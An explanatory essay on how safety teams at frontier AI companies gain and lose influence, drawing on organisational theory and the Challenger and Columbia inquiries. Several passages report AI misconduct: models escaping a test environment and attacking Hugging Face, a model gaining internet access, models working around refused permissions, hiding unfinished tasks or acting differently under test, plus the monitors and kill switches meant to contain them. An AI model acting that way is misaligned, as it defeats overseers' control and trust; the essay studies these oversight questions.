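# Safety teams and internal dissent in companies developing frontier AI

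## What safety teams do and where their influence comes from

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). In training, computers adjust billions of a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and succeeds at practice tasks. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers have to test a new model to learn what it can do and whether it does what the company wants. Safety teams, whose main task is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of a company's AI systems, do much of this testing. They work alongside product teams, who build and release what the company sells. The two compete for researchers, money and compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models.

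Since 2023 many of these companies have published frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test for severe risks and which protections they will add as their models improve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of them. The policies give safety staff duties, but most disputes inside these companies begin because a duty to test a model does not include the power to hold it back.

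### The work of safety staff

Alignment researchers study whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including in situations that nobody has tried. They cannot test every situation, so they rely on proxies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three. Fixed tests check for known failures, such as a model working around an explicit refusal of permission or hiding from a user that it could not finish a task. Observation during training and everyday use picks up behaviour that no test anticipated. AI agents also search for ways to make a model misbehave. A capable model may notice when it is in a fixed test, which makes the results less reliable. OpenAI expected such models to behave better under test than in real use, but found that models prone to guessing at a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use. Models with better test scores still tended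 to do better outside the test, so the scores remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

Dangerous-capability testers examine what someone could do with a model if they tried to cause harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy the company adopted in April 2025 and began to rewrite in August 2026, they track risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker may find a way past refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the initial automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

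Safeguards staff build protections such as those in Anthropic's 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026): limits on who can use which version of a model, programs that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that looks for patterns afterwards, and quick repairs when a user finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that defeats the model's refusals. Security staff protect the weights from theft and maintain the sandboxes, sealed computing environments in which researchers train and test models. Policy staff write the safety policies and deal with governments. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. The framework covers, among other things, risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

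Companies divide these groups differently, so a count of "safety staff" depends a good deal on whether it includes security and policy. A comparison between two companies can be wrong just because their staff were counted differently.

### From training to release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by its own staff) and external deployment (release to customers). Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

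Security requirements can hold up work in the research stage, as happened with OpenAI's model Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its policy. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. It kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped many Astra and cyber workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that until a training run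 meets the requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, saying that with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as an aspiration for now.

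Internal use comes next, and it carries its own risks. Staff at this stage can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post. The clearest published example concerns a different model, which OpenAI had trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is the company's account of its own success, but it does establish that a model can be moved back to an earlier stage.

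Before release, the testers' findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about and decides whether the policy covers a model when this is unclear. It only makes a recommendation on the release itself. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the panel's advice, and the board may reverse the decision.

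Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a formal role to one safety post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the second version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model stayed below a dangerous threshold. Under the third version, from February 2026, the officer oversees compliance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a role in choosing directors, must approve a risk report when the decision to proceed depends partly on how much the model adds to existing risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, regret that the company did not require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

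METR found that nine of the twelve company policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy was in both groups, but the company has since dropped language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It says it remains free to pause. Even a firm promise to halt binds the company as a whole and does not necessarily give anyone on a safety team the power to invoke it.

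### Five sources of influence

Titles and promises are poor guides to a safety team's influence. Five things are easier to measure, at least for someone with access to the company's records.

| Source | What it means | What one could count |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff with the skill and seniority to do the work | Headcount, share of research staff, departures, unfilled posts |
| Compute | Computing power that the team can direct to its own questions | Share promised, share delivered, waiting time |
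| Access | Models, data and internal discussion open to the team | Days between first access and release, versions seen, channels closed |
| Stop authority | The recognised power to halt a release, a training run or an operation | Halts ordered, by whom, and how many a superior reversed |
| Independent reporting line | A chain of managers, outside product, who set the team's budget and pay | Steps to the chief executive or board, who decides bonuses |

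Compute is the easiest of these to misread, because compute used to run safeguards is different from compute promised to a safety team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. That is a large share to give up, but it goes to running a safeguard, and safety researchers may still have to wait for machines to study their own questions. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of the compute it had then secured was made to a particular team.

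The power to stop work also depends on both technical controls and who may use them. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a central control that can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access on 20 September. The control's speed matters in an emergency, but a safety team's influence depends more on who may give the order without asking permission first.

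Reporting lines are hard to see from outside, as a dispute in August 2026 showed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and spread its work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risk areas, but they disagree over whether a team still exists. Neither account establishes whether anyone can still present all the risks together to the chief executive without going through a manager who is also responsible for a launch date.

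A safety team can have plenty of one source of influence and very little of another. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors", who so far have extensive access to models but little access to the people who know where the problems are. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research, which sent six people for four months. They get unreleased models, training checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training), training data, monitoring records and compute for their own tests. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack.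 If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

### How staff object

Most dissent in a company takes the form of a remark, such as an engineer telling a manager that a test was too easy or writing in a discussion thread that a launch should wait a week. The next step up is a question to someone with formal responsibility. Anthropic created a route for this in 2026, which lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches of its safety policy before they accuse anyone. A formal complaint goes on record. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

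Ordinary staff need facts to object at this level, so it matters what they may read. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advisory panel's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive material. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who hold regular clearance.

Employees can also act outside the company's internal channels. An open letter makes a shared concern public and gives its signers some protection in numbers. Employees who resign lose their influence inside the company, but may gain influence outside it if they publicly explain why they left. Disclosure to a regulator, a court or a journalist carries the greatest legal risk, since it may involve confidential documents. Scholars of organisations call objection from within "voice" and departure "exit". Whistleblowing, the reporting of suspected wrongdoing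 or danger to someone able to act, can happen inside the company or outside it.

People do not always take these steps in order. Some resign without having complained, and some complain for years. Retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern, can begin at the first remark. It can take less visible forms than dismissal, such as a smaller role or exclusion from the meeting where the decision is made.

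### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of organisations explain why a sensible manager might overrule a correct warning, and they suggest where to look, but they don't show how often it happens. Accident inquiries in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power provide far more detail, because investigators could compel testimony and read internal memos. But these inquiries start from a disaster, so a warning that looks unmistakable in the report may have been one of dozens that day, most of them false alarms.

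Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by varying only whether a boss invites criticism. But their subjects usually have little to lose, while an AI researcher may have a career and a large shareholding at stake. Surveys cover real workplaces and can estimate how common silence is, but they depend on people's willingness to admit that they kept quiet, and a correlation between silence and accidents does not show which caused the other. Laws and company policies show what a person is entitled to do, but not whether anyone dares to do it.

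Reports from AI companies are the most direct evidence but also the most distorted, because the cases that become public are a biased sample. In an invented example, staff at one company raise 1,000 safety objections over a few years, and managers accept 800 and overrule 200. An accepted objection gives nobody a reason to go to the press, so only 1 in 100 becomes public, compared with 1 in 4 of those overruled. The public record then holds 8 accepted objections and 50 overruled ones, which suggests that managers overrule their safety staff 86% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. The same distortion occurs whenever overruled objections are much more likely to become public than accepted ones.

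The bias can also run the other way. Staff who fear retaliation or have signed confidentiality agreements may keep an overruled objection to themselves, and companies choose which of their own pauses to write about. The incidents described in lawsuits are no more a random sample than those in newspapers, because plaintiffs pick the ones that help their case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents of "loss of control" and of a culture that puts growth before safety. A lawsuit can at least force a company to hand over documents it would never have published.

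Public cases can therefore show that something has happened, and often how, but not how frequently it happens. Estimating that would require a record of all objections, including those that managers quickly accepted. Much of that record, if it exists, is in the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors may not read.

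## Theories of why safety staff are overruled

Most explanations of why managers overrule safety staff come from outside the AI companies. Sociologists, engineers and economists developed the older theories by studying nuclear plants, aircraft carriers, ferries and railways. A newer theory is a mathematical model of rival AI developers. The theories differ considerably on whether adding a safety team makes an organisation safer.

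### Normal accident theory

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and operators could have handled any of the four on its own. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

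Perrow argues that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, failures in separate parts can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers understand how it fails even if they can't stop it. Serious accidents may be very rare in a system with both properties, but Perrow calls them "normal" because they follow from the design.

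If this is right, an extra team of checkers may do little good. Its members can't foresee combinations of failures much better than the designers could, and their procedures make the system more complicated. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which set out the theory, that precautions can even create new kinds of accident. It is also hard to know where to put the team. Tight coupling calls for central command, because only people at the top can see the whole system, while complex interactions call for decisions by those closest to the fault. Perrow's remedy is to make dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled, shrink them, or give them up. A safety team with the power to demand such changes would matter much more than one that inspects the existing design.

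Most accidents are preventable failures of a single part, and Perrow's explanation of these fits overruled safety staff better. A large reinsurance company found that it made more money by moving premiums between currencies than it lost on bad risks. It hired more financial staff, cut its property inspectors and encouraged the rest to insure overly risky buildings. Losses rose, but the trading gains more than covered them, and the public suffered more fires and explosions. The company could therefore have no financial reason to act on its inspectors' warnings, even when they were accurate.

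A fair test of the theory would rate systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes Perrow's admission that he may have done the reverse, inferring the properties from a rough idea of how often each system failed. Even so, his ratings don't match the records well. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners crash very rarely and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining and oil refining, which he or his critics place lower on the scale, have been far more dangerous. Perrow also concedes that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. The theory therefore explains little about the cases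 in which someone gave a clear warning.

### High-reliability theory

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. According to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, the first three they studied were the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Karl Weick soon joined them, and the researchers looked for habits that the three organisations had in common.

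*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) describes five such habits and uses a fire in New Mexico to show what happens without them. In May 2000 a crew lit the fire to clear 300 acres of dry growth. It escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did $1 billion of damage.

People in a high-reliability organisation are preoccupied with failure, so they treat a small lapse as a symptom of something larger. In New Mexico, a planned burn went ahead although four others nearby had escaped in the previous fortnight. People in high-reliability organisations are also reluctant to simplify. The New Mexico crew's leader had rated the job with the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake, so a fairly difficult burn looked like an easier one. Sensitivity to operations means that people keep watching the work itself, but while the fire grew, the dispatch office argued about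 whether policy allowed it to send help. Commitment to resilience means being able to recover once something has gone wrong. By the time help came, the crew had worked for almost thirty hours. Finally, people in these organisations defer to expertise, whatever the expert's rank. When the crew's leader asked for twenty fresh firefighters at three in the morning, a temporary dispatcher replied that the decision would have to wait for a supervisor, who came in at seven.

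That call is a small but exact example of a hierarchy overruling an expert. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations would expect a safety team to help if decisions move to its members when they know most. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies the 1999 version of the list to AI. In that version, anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations. But a safety team can also do harm if its presence leads everyone else to relax. Weick and Sutcliffe suspect that this happened in New Mexico after a famous firefighter took charge, because others may have assumed that he would notice anything wrong. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this research, points out that Weick and Sutcliffe's advice leaves out a powerful safety executive independent of production, which other writers consider important.

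The evidence for the five habits has a serious weakness, which Roberts acknowledges. Most of the research begins by picking organisations that the researchers already think are reliable. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many organisations with the same habits had disasters. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations first studied had unusually stable technology and often had safety as their main purpose. They also discuss the famous example of stop authority, in which the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing. This worked so well, they explain, because the sailor could only stop a landing, and stopping one was nearly always safe. But a pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft.

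The theory would be in doubt if organisations rated in advance as strong on the five habits went on to have as many accidents as similar organisations rated as weak. Its defenders could still dismiss this result by saying after each accident that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes such a reply.

### Sagan's test

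In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons to test the two theories against each other. The case favoured high-reliability theory because commanders had every reason to put safety first, and they had money, strict discipline and several layers of safeguards. If such an organisation still had frequent close calls, some of them caused by its safeguards, that would support Perrow's pessimism.

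Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In *Limits of safety*, a conference paper on this research, Sagan gives three reasons for such events. Two follow Perrow: extra safety devices can share a hidden weakness, and in a tightly coupled system one failure quickly causes others. The third is political, because members of an organisation have interests of their own that limit what it learns from its accidents. Perrow accepted this third reason as an important addition to the theory. Of the three, it matters most for safety teams, because the people with the best evidence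 of danger may also have the most to lose by sharing it.

The result was less decisive than it sounds. Leveson and colleagues observe that the same close calls can be read as proof of luck or as proof that the defences held. Neither theory included a threshold, set in advance, for how many close calls would count against it. Sagan did show that a good accident record can hide many problems, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that managers were right to overrule a warning.

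### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how careful people can come to accept a danger they would once have refused. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It begins when a test or an operation produces a result outside the expected range, and engineers formally recognise that the risk has increased. They study the result, find a reason to think it tolerable, such as a backup or a spare margin, and record it as an acceptable risk. The operation then goes ahead without harm. At the next review, engineers treat that success as evidence that the risk is acceptable, and they use the result that once caused alarm as the new standard of comparison.

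Suppose an AI company expects a new model never to work around a restriction in 1,000 test runs, but the model does so twice. The safety team finds that monitoring caught both cases, and managers approve a limit of five. The release goes well. The next model does it five times and passes, and the one after that does it nine times, so someone proposes a limit of ten. A researcher who objects now has to argue against two successful releases and a limit that the safety team helped set. Managers could overrule the researcher without breaking a rule or hiding anything.

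Two other conditions make the process hard to interrupt. Staff become so used to pressure to produce that they no longer see it as pressure. Information is also lost as it moves up an organisation, because each level passes on a summary. A concern that took an engineer ten pages to explain may reach the executive as a one-line note that the team has reviewed the risk. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone intending to conceal anything.

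The same steps also describe ordinary learning, which is a problem for the theory. Engineers see many odd results, most of them harmless, and treating each as an emergency would stop all work. After an accident, an investigator can always find the exception that mattered and say it was a mistake to accept it. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to log exceptions as managers granted them, including on projects that ended well, and see whether projects with more exceptions later had more accidents. If they did not, accepted exceptions would be poor predictors of accidents. Experiments on how people judge near misses can isolate one step, treating a lucky escape as a sign of safety, but they can't test the whole chain.

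### Drift towards the boundary

In Vaughan's account, engineers look at a danger and accept it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how an organisation can approach an accident without anyone having looked at the danger as a whole. He pictured daily work as movement inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

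Written rules never settle every detail, so people try small variations in how they do a job. Managers push them away from the financial edge by rewarding whatever is cheaper, and the workers' own wish to save effort pushes them away from the workload edge. Both pressures lead towards the safety edge. People usually feel these pressures every day but may go years without feeling the danger. Backup protections make the safety edge harder to see, because nothing visible happens when one of several defences lapses. Staff in each department may cut a margin while relying on a protection that another department has already weakened. Eventually a normal variation in somebody's work sets off an accident.

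Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People responsible for the ship, harbour, cargo, passengers and timetables had each made savings that looked reasonable for their own part of the operation, but none of them could see how their decisions combined.

In Rasmussen's model, a safety team pushes against other pressures, such as the pressure to save money. He thought safety campaigns could hold the safety margin only while they continued, because the other pressures never stop. He also warned that people tend to use up a wider margin by working closer to the limit. He preferred to make the limit visible and let staff practise working near it. He even argued that when the law sets safety goals and leaves companies to choose the means, a separate safety organisation becomes obsolete, because safety becomes one of every manager's aims. This is the sharpest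 disagreement with those who want an independent safety executive. It is also awkward for Rasmussen's own model, because the managers who take over the safety work are the ones under the most pressure to save money.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the theory's assumptions produce this behaviour, but not that real organisations satisfy them. Evidence against the theory would be an organisation that kept its safety margins for many years under heavy cost pressure, with no accident and no steady counter-pressure to explain it. In practice, researchers usually locate the limit of safe operation only after someone has crossed it. Rasmussen counted Bhopal and Chernobyl as cases of drift under competitive pressure, while Perrow attributed them to large, avoidable mistakes. Neither theory provides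 a way to decide which description is right.

Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt to combine the theories as stages over time. An organisation starts with high-reliability habits, local practice slowly departs from written procedure, and people are then unprepared when they suddenly have to coordinate tightly. This account is plausible, but it fits any history, since a safe decade can be assigned to the early stage and a disaster to the late one. Measuring the gap between procedure and practice while things were still going well would make it testable.

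### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) addresses why some objectors get their way, which none of these theories explains. It begins with Nigeria's state railway, which gave poor service even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most determined complainers. Losing their fares had little effect because the government covered the railway's losses.

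Hirschman argued that the option of leaving strengthens objectors, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose. But when leaving is easy, people are also tempted to go without arguing, and those who care most about quality tend to go first. The threat of leaving works best when the person is hard to replace and managers would feel the loss. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps people in place long enough to argue, but too much of it can make the threat of leaving less credible. American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government lost much of their influence once colleagues could count on them not to resign.

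Departures can make a safety team less likely to object. Suppose that four members would see a fault in a release plan and that each has a 30% chance of speaking up, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks up is 76%. If two of them leave and their replacements don't see the fault, it falls to 51%. The true fall would probably be larger, because people who leave in protest are usually more willing to speak up than their colleagues.

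Hirschman also considered people who can't escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. A citizen who resigns from a government, for example, still has to live under its policies. An AI researcher who fears a worldwide catastrophe is in the same position. Such a person may stay to prevent something worse. That reason seems stronger as the company becomes more dangerous, so taken to its conclusion, it is a reason never to resign.

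The theory fits past events too easily, because it can explain both why managers give way after a resignation (the threat was credible) and why they carry on (the company has lost its critics). It makes firmer predictions about who leaves and what follows. Managers should concede more to staff they can't easily replace, and objections should become rarer, or fail more often, after the most critical people go. If a company's remaining staff objected as often and as successfully as before, the idea that departures weaken internal dissent would be wrong for that company.

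### The race model

Managers may also overrule a warning they fully believe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

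Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. If both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins and there is no risk. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting safety below 0.9, and the stronger team can then respond by cutting its own safety.

| Move | Safety, stronger team | Safety, weaker team | Scores | Winner | Chance of disaster |
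|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 and −0.50 | Stronger | 0% |
| Weaker team cuts | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.40 and −0.35 | Weaker | 15% |
| Stronger team replies | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.30 and −0.35 | Stronger | 10% |
| Weaker team cuts again | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.30 and −0.25 | Weaker | 25% |
| Stronger team replies | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.20 and −0.25 | Stronger | 20% |

The teams keep cutting safety until the weaker one would gain nothing from another cut. To overtake a rival whose safety is *s*, the weaker team must drop to just below *s* − 0.1. Winning would then be worth about *s* − 0.1 to it, while letting the rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two are equal when *s* = 0.1/*e*, or in general when *s* equals the gap in capability divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, the stronger team ends with a safety level of 0.1. It still wins, but the chance of disaster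 is 90%. If enmity were 0.5, the chance would be 80%, and at 0.1 the stronger team could maintain complete safety.

The stronger team's safety staff might now ask for more precautions. If managers raise safety from 0.1 to 0.15, the weaker team can win with a level just under 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to about 95%. If they raise it to 0.3, the weaker team can win at just under 0.2, and the chance falls to about 80%. The common objection that caution only hands the lead to a less careful rival therefore holds for a small increase but not for a large one, provided that the rival cuts safety no more than it needs to. The managers lose the race in both cases, so they have a motive to refuse even if they accept all of their safety team's figures.

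Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is more likely when teams know one another's capabilities. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance is 80%.

These numbers depend on the assumption that every precaution slows development. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that teams may need some kinds of safety to build anything that works. Leveson and colleagues' model of NASA's plans for a return to the Moon supports this idea. In their model, pushing for faster development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because of rework, and greatly reduced safety. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. The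 model that produced the AI race numbers also assumes a single race with a single finish, whereas AI companies release new systems repeatedly and a company that comes second can try again.

The race model predicts that companies will shorten their safety testing when a rival catches up, which outsiders could check with dates alone. If a company kept its testing time unchanged after rivals had caught up several times, that would be evidence against the model, but only if someone had estimated enmity beforehand. Otherwise, with a gap of 0.1, a defender of the model can explain a reckless company by setting enmity at 1 and a perfectly careful one by setting it at 0.1.

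## Accident inquiries in spaceflight and aviation

After the loss of two space shuttles and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, American investigators questioned both the people who had raised concerns and the managers who had gone ahead. Aviation also has two long-running programmes to encourage warnings before accidents happen, one through training and the other through confidential reports.

### Challenger

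The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure had to push the first ring into place within a fraction of a second. Cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to move. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

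The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from both sides of the argument over whether to launch. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers alerted NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and the two sides began a long conference call at 8:45 that evening.

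The engineers' evidence supported the right conclusion, but it was limited. On the 53°F flight, gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Someone on the call replied that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left far more soot, but when NASA asked him for figures on the danger, he had none. He and a colleague had been trying to get better data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, still recommended against launching below 53°F.

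George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said on the call that he was appalled, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. He later explained that he was appalled by the company's reading of some of the data. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol wanted a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without one, and said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty.

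At that point Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its advice, but its managers, not its engineers, had the power to do so. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they needed a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided that Thiokol would recommend launching. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second would hold if the first did not. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

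Lund later tried to explain this change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that they could never have proved this, since five of the six joints of this type held even on Challenger. The two sides hardly disputed the measurements, and the same evidence would have stopped the launch if NASA had asked for proof that the joints were safe.

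The witnesses disagreed about whether NASA had pressured Thiokol to approve the launch. Boisjoly felt pressure in NASA's questions, but Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final decision had never heard about the argument, because Mulloy considered it settled at his level. They also didn't know that Marshall had formally restricted launches in 1985 because of O-ring damage, or that Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

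None of this testimony mentioned NASA's safety staff. The commission was so surprised that it called its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite them to the call. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware and whose deputy was Hardy. A safety officer who objected that night would have been contradicting the director's deputy. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across NASA. Of the chief engineer's staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

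The safety staff had also missed a pattern that they could have found without any special authority. This type of joint had O-ring trouble on one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability at Marshall, admitted that when the data is put together, it "just jumps off the page at you". But NASA had cut its safety staff after declaring the shuttle operational, just as flights became more frequent. In 1983 it had also stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The director of safety at another NASA centre had proposed that change to streamline the paperwork.

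The commission thought that an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident. Safety staff could plausibly have done so by finding the pattern in the data months earlier. It is less convincing that they could have changed the outcome of the call, because engineers who knew the joint better than any safety officer lost the argument there.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through the hole the foam had made and melted the wing from inside. Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven. NASA had learned of the strike on the second day of the flight from film of the launch. The film did not show how bad the damage was, so engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing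 in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests for pictures of the damaged shuttle. The head of the group that studied launch film made the first on day two of the flight. On day six, a manager at a contractor made another by phone, and Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, sent a third by e-mail. A shuttle manager called the Defense Department, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped. The board counted eight missed opportunities to learn more about the damage. At the last, on day 14, a senior official accepted an offer of pictures as long as taking them didn't interfere with anything else, but nobody took any.

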